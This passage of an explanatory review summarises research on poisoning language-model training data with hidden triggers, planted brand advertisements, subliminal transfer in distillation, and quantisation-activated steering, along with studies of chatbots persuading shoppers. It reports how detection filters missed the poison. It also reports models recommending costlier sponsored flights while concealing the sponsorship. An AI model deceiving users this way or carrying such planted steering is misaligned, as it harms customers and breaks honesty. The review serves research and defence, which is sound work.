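Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a poisoner must plant more text as models and their datasets grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The planted documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents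 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Making a chatbot recommend a kettle may take more than 250 flattering reviews. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a simple behaviour. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing else in the data trained the model to respond to it differently. A real brand may appear in thousands of documents, many of them indifferent or critical. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

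They also did not give the models the later training that would turn them into assistants. In a related experiment, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pre-training on clean text. The planted behaviour slowly weakened.

The results undermine the reassuring idea that a large dataset protects a model simply by diluting a few bad documents. Clean documents may still protect the model where they contradict the poisoned ones, as honest printer reviews might.

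### Advertisements in a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them on worked examples of such reasoning. People share these datasets freely. One of them, OpenThoughts-114k, had about 76,000 downloads a month from Hugging Face when Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues examined the risk in *Thought-Transfer* (2026).

The team altered the reasoning for ten organic chemistry questions in a dataset of 1,000, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. Anyone who checked the answers would find them correct. The altered reasoning mentioned *The Organic Chemist*, a textbook that doesn't exist. After training on the dataset, Qwen2.5-14B recommended the book in 79% of its answers to 100 new questions about learning organic chemistry. The original model never recommended it, nor did the trained model when asked about other subjects.

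In another version, the ten chemistry examples contained passing references to NordVPN, a real VPN service the researchers chose as an example. The trained model then suggested NordVPN in 69% of its answers about online privacy, up from zero, even though the dataset had no questions on that subject. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as behaviour passing between unrelated tasks. The altered reasoning itself linked the service to protecting data, which makes the result a little less surprising. Searching the dataset for "NordVPN" would have revealed the manipulation, but only to someone who knew to look for that name.

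Planting a false idea was harder than planting a name. When the team tried to teach the model that VPNs provide complete anonymity, the model made that claim in 22% of its answers. Discussing a similar attempt in chemistry, the team suggests that such claims have to compete with correct information from pre-training. The experiments suggest that a mild promotion, such as "NordVPN is one option", is easier to plant than a false one, such as "NordVPN makes you untraceable".

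Further training did not reliably remove the advertisements. In one run, the model recommended the textbook in 81% of its answers, and in 80% after the team trained it on an equal amount of clean reasoning data. The team also gave a smaller, 3-billion-weight model preference training on mathematics problems. The advertising's success rate fell from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, which a developer would be unlikely to accept in exchange.

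The model's score on the same mathematics test rose from 78% to 88.2% after training on the poisoned dataset, which gives developers an incentive to use it. The gain may have had nothing to do with the altered examples, because the comparison is with a model that had not trained on the dataset at all. But it shows that good benchmark scores are no evidence that the training data is clean.

Automated checks did poorly. The team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for inconsistent reasoning without telling it what to expect. It caught 18% of the more carefully written poisoned examples at a setting that wrongly rejected 14% of the clean ones.

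### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss poisoned data that does almost nothing on its own but produces a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean data of the same kind.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 others that the normal model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training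 on the first 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

Surprisingly, number lists can carry a habit of speaking German, but this depends on the two models sharing the same starting weights, a topic that belongs under distillation. The effect of the clean data does not depend on shared weights. Clarke and colleagues also found it when they trained models on obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book, again tied to the name Michael. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded nineteenth-century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised the figure to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B.

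Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly settles on the task, and the habit stays out of sight when a user asks for a story instead. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple statistical model gives the share of the planted behaviour that appears when a user mentions the trigger:

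L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The parameter q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task makes up most of each prompt and the trigger is only a name.

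If a is 50 and c is 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%. The team chose these constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for it. But the formula reproduces the general pattern, including the finding that replacing the clean lists with general instruction data removed the German altogether.

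The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that clean data makes little difference, but Souly and colleagues planted behaviours that models learned easily. Clarke and colleagues cite other work in which clean data weakened the poison. The effect of clean data seems to depend on how closely it resembles the poisoned data and on how ambiguous the poisoned examples are.

This could matter for the hobbyist who made Alder-Kitchen. If every slanted cooking conversation in the stranger's dataset mentioned a certain supermarket, a trial run on that dataset alone might reveal nothing. But after the hobbyist added thousands of ordinary cooking conversations, the model might learn to promote a brand of pan whenever a user mentioned the supermarket. This example is an extrapolation, since the closest the team came to testing a brand was planting a preference for owls. They also worked with only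 two small language models, usually trained adapters instead of all the weights, and did not test pre-training.

### Larger models are not safer

The broadest test so far suggests that more capable models are more susceptible to slanted examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. One of the three datasets contained hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality, and the other two tested harmful requests and insecure code. Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma-2 family, where larger models seemed to resist better.

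The team also fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's own service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the slanted version of GPT-4o mini but not the other two.

Susceptibility also rose with size in some brand experiments, namely those that taught OPT models to mention McDonald's and Qwen models to recommend the invented textbook. But Yan and colleagues found little difference between models with 7 and 13 billion weights for negative slants, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in their product comparisons. Size is also not the only factor, since Llama-2-7B resisted the McDonald's examples better than the original Llama-7B when those examples made up 5% or less of the data.

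A plausible explanation for the general trend is that a large part of a model's capability is its ability to learn from few examples. The same ability that lets it learn a new format from a handful of good demonstrations also lets it learn a preference from a handful of slanted ones.

### How far the results carry

The experiments most closely resemble small fine-tunes in real practice. Someone who trains an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model on a few thousand conversations from the web is doing much the same thing as these researchers, with similar tools. If some of those conversations are slanted, the model will probably pick up the slant.

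A fine-tuner who wants the slant has an easier job than the attackers in these studies. Most of the experiments poison only a small percentage of the training data, because they simulate an outsider trying to escape a developer's notice. People who train their own models can use as much slanted data as they like, check the result and try again. Shu and colleagues mention that model owners could use the method for advertising, but did not study this.

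The evidence is weaker for the flagship models of large laboratories, which are often many times larger than the models in the pre-training experiments. Their developers also filter the data and train the models much more extensively after pre-training. No study here followed a brand preference from the public web through that whole process. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o show that large models readily absorb a slant from fine-tuning data, but not that an outsider could get the slant into that data.

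It is also unclear how well the results apply to subtle steering, because most of the brand experiments planted something conspicuous. A person who asked the poisoned Qwen model ten questions about chemistry textbooks would see the same nonexistent book about eight times. A company that wanted to avoid attention would aim for something more like Ostrel's rise from 20% to 35% of the model's recommendations, among real competitors that were already in its training data.

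Smaller doses produced smaller effects in the Biden experiment, so a poisoner could perhaps choose the strength of a preference by adjusting the number of examples. But a weak preference might be easier for later training to erase. Researchers could test this directly by planting a modest preference for a real product in a current open-weight model, asking it open questions about what to buy, and comparing its answers with those of a second copy trained on the same questions with honest answers.

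## What survives when a model is copied, compressed or retrained

An exact copy of a steered model gives the same steered answers because it has the same weights. But many people use versions derived from a released model, such as a smaller student model, a quantised file or a fine-tune. In laboratory tests, preferences that researchers planted usually passed from teacher models to students and often survived further training. Some stayed hidden until a user compressed or retrained the model.

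### From teacher to student

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias*, Chaudhari and colleagues at Northeastern University and Google DeepMind tested whether advertising passes from a teacher model to a student model through distillation. They invented a company called Gibble and fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. Only 25 of the examples, all summaries of product reviews, promoted Gibble. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, including summarising reviews, and the team trained the student, the smaller Gemma2-2B, on its answers. The poisoner had no access to the student or its training.

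In one example, a customer complained that thin glass had broken and cut their feet. The student summarised the complaint and then suggested exploring the alternatives on Gibble Shopping.

The teacher mentioned Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither mentioned it on other tasks, and models trained without the poisoned examples never mentioned it at all. The student's higher rate alone is weak evidence of amplification, because both figures are averages of three runs, and the runs varied by about as much as the two averages differ.

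The team found much clearer amplification when they tried to spread the advertising as widely as possible. They used 50 poisoned examples from a variety of tasks, then tested both models on tasks that neither had trained on. The teacher mentioned Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%.

A likely reason is that the student's training data contained far more advertising than the teacher's. Gibble appeared in 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples. But the poisoned teacher mentioned it in about 69% of its answers on the distillation tasks, so roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples would have contained an advertisement.

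The advertising also passed between Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Each cell below shows the teacher's rate of mentioning Gibble, followed by the student's.

| Teacher and student | Review summaries (25 examples) | Unseen tasks (50 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 69.4% → 76.9% | 5.6% → 33.4% |
| Qwen2-14B, Qwen2-7B | 93.2% → 95.6% | 1.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2-14B, Gemma2-2B | 93.2% → 97.2% | 1.6% → 46.8% |
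| Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 55.6% → 74.6% | 4.4% → 44.8% |

The teacher and student don't need similar weights for this to work, because the word "Gibble" appears in the text the student is trained to imitate. Training the student on the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text raised the rate by up to another four percentage points.

Chaudhari and colleagues also planted slants that had no fixed wording. One teacher learned to suggest a meat dish when summarising reviews of recipes, even vegetarian ones. It did so in 46.8% of its summaries, and its student did so in 72.4%. This is closer to subtle steering than the Gibble advertisements are, because a search for a brand name would not find it.

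Traits may not keep growing stronger through a long line of models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits were rarely amplified over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, and in the examples it gives, they more often held steady or faded.

### Why the data filters missed Gibble

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on 500 questions from five subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so this benchmark did not reveal the poisoning. The team then tried three ways of finding the poisoned examples in the teacher's training data, and all of them failed.

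Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, so a filter can use it to catch garbled or unnatural writing. The poisoned replies had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean ones, so they looked more natural by this measure. But the test may have favoured them, because the same model, Gemma2-27B, both wrote the poisoned replies and measured their perplexity.

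The bias detectors looked for insults, hurtful language and negative attitudes towards groups of people. A polite recommendation for a shop contains none of these. One detector classified 61.4% of the clean replies as negative, compared with 32.9% of the poisoned ones.

Finally, the team asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2-32B, to rate each example for bias from 1 to 10. Its scores for the Gibble summaries were indistinguishable from those for clean examples of other tasks. The team did not tell the model what kind of bias to look for, and a developer checking data from an outside supplier usually wouldn't know either.

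Chaudhari and colleagues propose writing specific rules for each task. For example, a summary of a product review should not suggest a different product, and generated code should use only libraries from an approved list. A language model would check each example against the rules for its task, and a person would review anything it flagged. They did not test this and accept that a determined attacker might get around it.

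Such a rule would probably have caught Gibble, because a review summary doesn't need to recommend a shop. It would be less useful for a shopping assistant, which has to name products. A recommendation for one good kettle looks harmless by itself, and the slant is visible only when someone counts how often each brand appears across the dataset. Clarke and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments with hidden triggers that checking training examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from them together.

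The Gibble experiments also favoured the poisoner in several ways. The students were small, with two or seven billion weights. The teacher was trained on each poisoned example ten times. The poisoned prompts came from the same tasks that the student's developer later used for distillation, and a real outsider would have to guess those tasks. Because Gibble doesn't exist, no clean training data competed with the advertising, and every mention was easy to count. A subtler slant towards a real brand might not pass to a student so reliably.

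### Preferences carried by unrelated text

A student can pick up a teacher's preference even from text that seems unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and train a student on those lists. The student then often names owls when asked about animals. In the original experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). The number lists that taught a model to speak German, described earlier, worked in the same way.

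Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting weights shared by teacher and student. A teacher model with a preference for owls generates slightly different numbers from one without it. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights tend to shift in the same direction as the teacher's did, and this shift brings the preference with it. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers through different weight changes.

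*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much a teacher and student model must have in common for a bias to pass between them. It mostly used Pythia-160M, a very small research model, and compared each student with others trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than any of the comparison students did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pre-training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared base model is not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference when the student learns from number lists.

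Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists kept 40–92% of the effect, which means that much of the preference was carried by how often the teacher used each number. In OLMo, another model family, they kept only 5–36%.

Shared weights mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. This is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animals. Leaving those names out of the training sharply reduced the effect.

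Ordinary writing can also pass a preference from one model family to another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed on favourable views of public figures, Catholicism and the United Kingdom through short answers to everyday questions, after filtering out anything that referred to the subject. Even when the filter was set up with full knowledge of what to look for, GPT-4.1 trained on a Gemma model's text named Ronald Reagan in 64% of its answers to "name your favourite" questions. Most of these datasets consisted entirely of the biased teacher's answers, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of biased answers, not their number. An outsider who could add only a few examples would probably achieve little, but a developer who distils from a single teacher normally trains only on that teacher's answers.

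Training text can pass on a preference even when its meaning is unrelated to that preference or contradicts it. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second copy of the model, trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases, had a preference for dolphins 19.1 points higher than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points, though a person reading that dataset would expect it to reduce the preference. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles, and the teacher and student were always the same model.

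Susceptibility also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports larger effects in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral, a small model from Mistral. Preferences for politicians seemed to transfer more strongly than preferences for animals.

If reading the data doesn't help, a developer could try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three such methods on three models. Their best method worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on only the 30% of number lists that it ranked highest produced the full effect, and removing the highest-ranked lists quickly reduced it. The same method worked less well for elephants,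 and ranking whole lists did almost nothing for most animals in OLMo-3-7B. Picking out individual numbers was more reliable than picking out whole lists.

Attribution also requires the developer to name the behaviour in question, so it helps only someone who already suspects a particular slant.

None of these subliminal learning studies tested a commercial brand. A student model could plausibly acquire a preference for a brand the same way, but the open method used with Gibble would be simpler for an advertiser and has worked across model families.

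### A clean original and a steered compressed file

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same compressed file. A model and its quantised version can therefore behave differently, and someone can create this difference on purpose.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, demonstrated this with the poisoned McDonald's data from the AutoPoison experiments. At full precision, their altered copies of Phi-2 and Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of answers to 1,500 general questions, about as rarely as the originals. After quantisation with standard software, Phi-2 mentioned it in 36–45% of answers, depending on the format, and Gemma-2b in 66–75%. The rate for Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft had trained specifically for safety, rose from 0.27% to as much as 72.3%.

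The altered full-precision models also scored close to the originals on most of the benchmarks. Someone could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still create an advertising model by compressing it.

This weakens the check described earlier, in which a suspicious downloader quantises Alder-Kitchen independently and compares the result with the file on offer. A match would show that the volunteer who made the smaller file had converted it honestly, but the file could still contain steering, because the hobbyist who uploaded Alder-Kitchen could have prepared the original so that compressing it introduced the steering.

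The 2024 study covered only simple rounding methods that users run themselves, on models with at most seven billion weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the more complex methods behind GGUF files. Across three models, the full-precision and quantised versions differed by up to 85 percentage points in how often they inserted the chosen content.

An attacker doesn't need to know how a user will compress or merge a model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared a single version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it with 13 common compression or merging methods. Before any of these changes, it mentioned McDonald's in 1% of its answers. The rate rose to 97% with two 4-bit formats and 92% with a GGUF format, but only to 5% with two methods that remove whole layers. A similar version of Qwen3-4B reached only 10% in the GGUF format,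 so the attack is far from certain to work in a given case.

Egashira and colleagues recommend testing the quantised model before deploying it. They also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising could disrupt the attack. In a version of the attack that made Phi-2 write insecure code, the noise raised the share of secure answers after quantisation from 18.5% to 97.5%, with little effect on benchmark scores. They did not try the noise on the advertising version, and they warn that it might have side effects that benchmarks miss.

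### What further training removes

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce a planted preference, so it could erase the preference by accident. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened or erased backdoors. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that were planted through instruction data and stayed highly active after training on other datasets.

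Whether planted behaviour survives later training seems to depend heavily on whether that training covers the same subject. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests both cases, retraining a poisoned model first on clean examples of the poisoned task and then on programming and mathematics. Examples on unrelated subjects would do little to cancel a preference, as in the original training.

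An experiment in *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation, although the team ran it to show that fine-tuning can set off a planted behaviour. They prepared two small models that rarely mentioned McDonald's until someone trained them further. They then fine-tuned the models on four ordinary datasets, none of which promoted the company, and asked them general questions.

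| Further training | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on general instructions suppressed the planted advertising because it taught the models to answer everyday questions normally. The other datasets did not cover such questions. Someone who fine-tuned one of these models for mathematics and tested it only on mathematics might never see the advertising.

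The attack was fragile. When the team trained an adapter for the Llama model instead of changing all its weights, the rates fell to between 0.2% and 8.8%. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, also removed most of the effect. The researchers worked only with models of up to three billion weights, and the altered models lost several points on some benchmarks. The advertising appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a user could catch it early by testing the model on everyday questions.

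Preference training removes some planted behaviours but not others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a triggered behaviour that came from 0.1% of the pre-training data and persisted through instruction tuning, preference training and a further round of reinforcement learning. It was stronger in larger models. Zhang and colleagues planted both product preferences and compliance with harmful requests in pre-training. The product preferences outlasted preference training, but the compliance, which safety training specifically targets, did not. Developers could target brand preferences too, by having people rank balanced recommendations above slanted ones, but they would need to cover the products that a sponsor might have chosen.

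The main evidence on merging concerns preferences hidden in a model in advance. Zhan and colleagues combined their altered Llama model with a clean fine-tune of the same base model, using a simple weighted method like the formula given earlier. The merged model mentioned McDonald's in every answer, although the altered model had done so in only 1%. Merging with four other models shared online gave rates of 90–99%. A different merging method produced 46%, and only 1% with Qwen3-4B.

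Those results do not show how merging affects an ordinary planted preference, which is already visible before the merge. The formula suggests that merging would often weaken the preference, because a merge usually keeps only part of each fine-tune's changes. But a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so keeping half of the change in weights could leave much more or much less than half of the steering effect.

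## Whether steering changes what people choose, and whether they notice

A sponsor profits from a planted preference only if it changes what people buy. In the most detailed experiments so far, chatbots that promoted certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose one of them, and most participants noticed no bias. But those chatbots were instructed to promote the books and their weights were unaltered, so the results apply only partly to steered open-weight models.

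### A bookshop with sponsored titles

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two experiments at Princeton University with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive. Software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore as appealing as the others on average, and someone picking a book at random would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

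One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

| Condition | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
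| Search placement | Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Shown first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The team found no significant differences between the five models in any condition, but could have missed moderate ones because each chat group had only about 80 people per model.

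The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by describing the others less favorably. Under the persuasion instruction, they used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the rest, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They also added caveats to the unsponsored books 55 points more often than to the sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Their praise was rarely demonstrably false.

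Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot gave more caveats about the competing books, and this correlation was stronger than the one for any kind of praise. The caveats may not have caused the choices, because the chatbots chose their tactics to suit each conversation. Still, a shopper on guard against exaggerated praise could easily miss a lukewarm sentence about a competing book.

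### How many people noticed

Detection accuracy is easy to misread. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored, and everyone who said no scored zero. For a whole group, this gives:

detection accuracy = share who reported bias × average accuracy of those who did

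In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported bias and their answers were 80.1% accurate. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of 17.9%. Few people noticed the steering, but those who did usually knew what the chatbot was promoting. The score doesn't penalise anyone for missing a sponsored book, so a person who saw three and correctly named one would score 100%.

When the chatbots concealed their intent, 14.6% of participants reported bias. Some of those reports probably came from general suspicion. The scores in the two placement groups imply that about a tenth of those participants also reported bias, even though nothing in those groups argued for a book.

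Concealment reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 20.5 points and cut detection accuracy by nearly half. Open persuasion raised that share about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, and concealed persuasion raised it about 21, so concealment also roughly halved the influence. The chatbots had mainly become more restrained, appealing less to readers' tastes and describing the competing books more fully. A sponsor might accept less influence if it feared exposure, but would not if it expected no consequences. The comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the team ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the last two in February.

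People noticed the steering more often in an earlier, simpler experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 discussed two products with each participant and subtly favoured one. About 61% of participants noticed. A one-sided argument is probably easier to spot when there are only two options. The researchers estimate that 36% of participants would have switched products if the chatbot had favoured the other one, although the purchase was hypothetical. The effect was weaker among people who noticed the steering, but still significant.

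Whether people notice manipulation also depends on its style. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral answers. The participants readily objected when an answer seemed to have a commercial agenda, but they often accepted flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behaviour.

### Whether people wanted the book

To test whether participants valued the books they had chosen, the Princeton team also offered each person one dollar in place of the book. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, reasoning that people pushed into a book they didn't want would have been more likely to take the money.

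But more than 60% of every group preferred $1 to a book that would typically cost $7. Most participants can't have cared much which book they got, so this is a weak test of conviction. Their indifference also suggests that their choice was unusually easy to influence.

The team then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, even though the labelled group had seen the labels throughout. A little under 40% of the persuasion groups had kept their books, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The share fell by 3.2 points under chat placement and did not change significantly in the search group.

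### What a "Sponsored" label does

Advertising law relies heavily on labels, but in the Princeton study, labels and a warning lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 points. The difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise, so the labels and warning may have helped somewhat.

Sponsorship labels did help people recognise the promotion, roughly doubling detection accuracy to 35.1%. That figure may be too low, because someone who read a label might not have considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased, and would have scored zero for saying so. A label also shows only which book has a sponsor, not that the chatbot is talking down the other four. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

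Many people miss labels. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. In some groups, the chatbot included brand promotions in its answers. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" icon said they had not noticed it. In the advertising groups, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions".

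Labelling the adverts also lowered people's ratings of the chatbot, GPT-4o. People who used it with unlabelled adverts rated it more credible and helpful than people who used it without adverts. Each group had only about 30 people, and the study measured opinions, not purchases. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which disclosing an advert reduced trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral. Advertisers therefore have a reason to avoid labels even if they don't expect labels to make people reject the product.

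User ratings could also encourage developers to make adverts less visible. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgments of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advert appeared. People tended to prefer positions where the advert was less visible. When the advert was labelled "Sponsored", their preference shifted towards the end of the answer. A developer who used such ratings for preference training might teach a model to make its adverts harder to notice, without anyone intending to deceive.

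Warnings may have similar limits outside advertising. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The more explicit labels slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people.

Keeping adverts out of the answer may work better than labelling them. ChatGPT shows adverts below the model's response, according to an audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives. Someone who deploys a downloaded model can control where adverts appear on the page, but that won't remove a preference already in the weights.

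### When the customer and the sponsor want different things

The Princeton sponsorships did participants very little harm, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a sharper conflict between the sponsor's interests and the customer's. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour certain airlines without requiring it. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

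Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among newer models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with the open-weight Qwen-3 Next at 70%. The average rate across all the models was 64.1% for customers who seemed well off and 48.6% for those who seemed poor. In the three open-weight families tested (Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama), larger models tended to treat customers worse.

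In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Models that brought up a sponsored alternative failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. For Llama-4 Maverick, the figure was between 74% and 96%, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship, but it hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any model's answers.

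Customers can resist this kind of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, adding short requests that an ordinary user could make. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models.

It is less clear that a table would help against altered weights. In the flight test, the model was given both options, so a table would show the price difference. A model that recommends headphones from memory also selects which ones go in the table, so it could leave out competing products.

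### From instructions to altered weights

None of these user studies gave people a model with a planted preference. Their setup is closest to an altered chat template, where someone could hide an instruction much like the Princeton one, and the model would probably follow it in much the same way. The main difference is that the Princeton software indicated to the chatbot which of the available books were sponsored. Someone writing a template before the model reached a shop would have to name a brand without knowing whether the shop would sell it.

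The effect of altered weights on what people choose is less certain. The Princeton chatbots adapted their arguments to each reader, whereas most experiments with poisoned data measured only whether a model named a brand or described it favorably. If a planted preference only puts one product first, its effect might be closer to the 26.8% in the chat placement group. Training examples that disparage competitors might teach a model to be more persuasive, but this has not been tested with real shoppers.

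Both open-weight models in the Princeton experiments were far larger than those a laptop can run. A smaller steered model might also be less convincing, since Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o influenced people more than the older GPT-3.5 did.

On the other hand, a planted preference can have a stronger effect than an instruction, as Yan and colleagues found with slanted answers about OpenAI. A steered model can also leave out competing products, so users can't choose them unless they find them elsewhere. The Princeton chatbots could not easily do this because the website displayed all five books.

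A rough formula connects a steering effect to sales:

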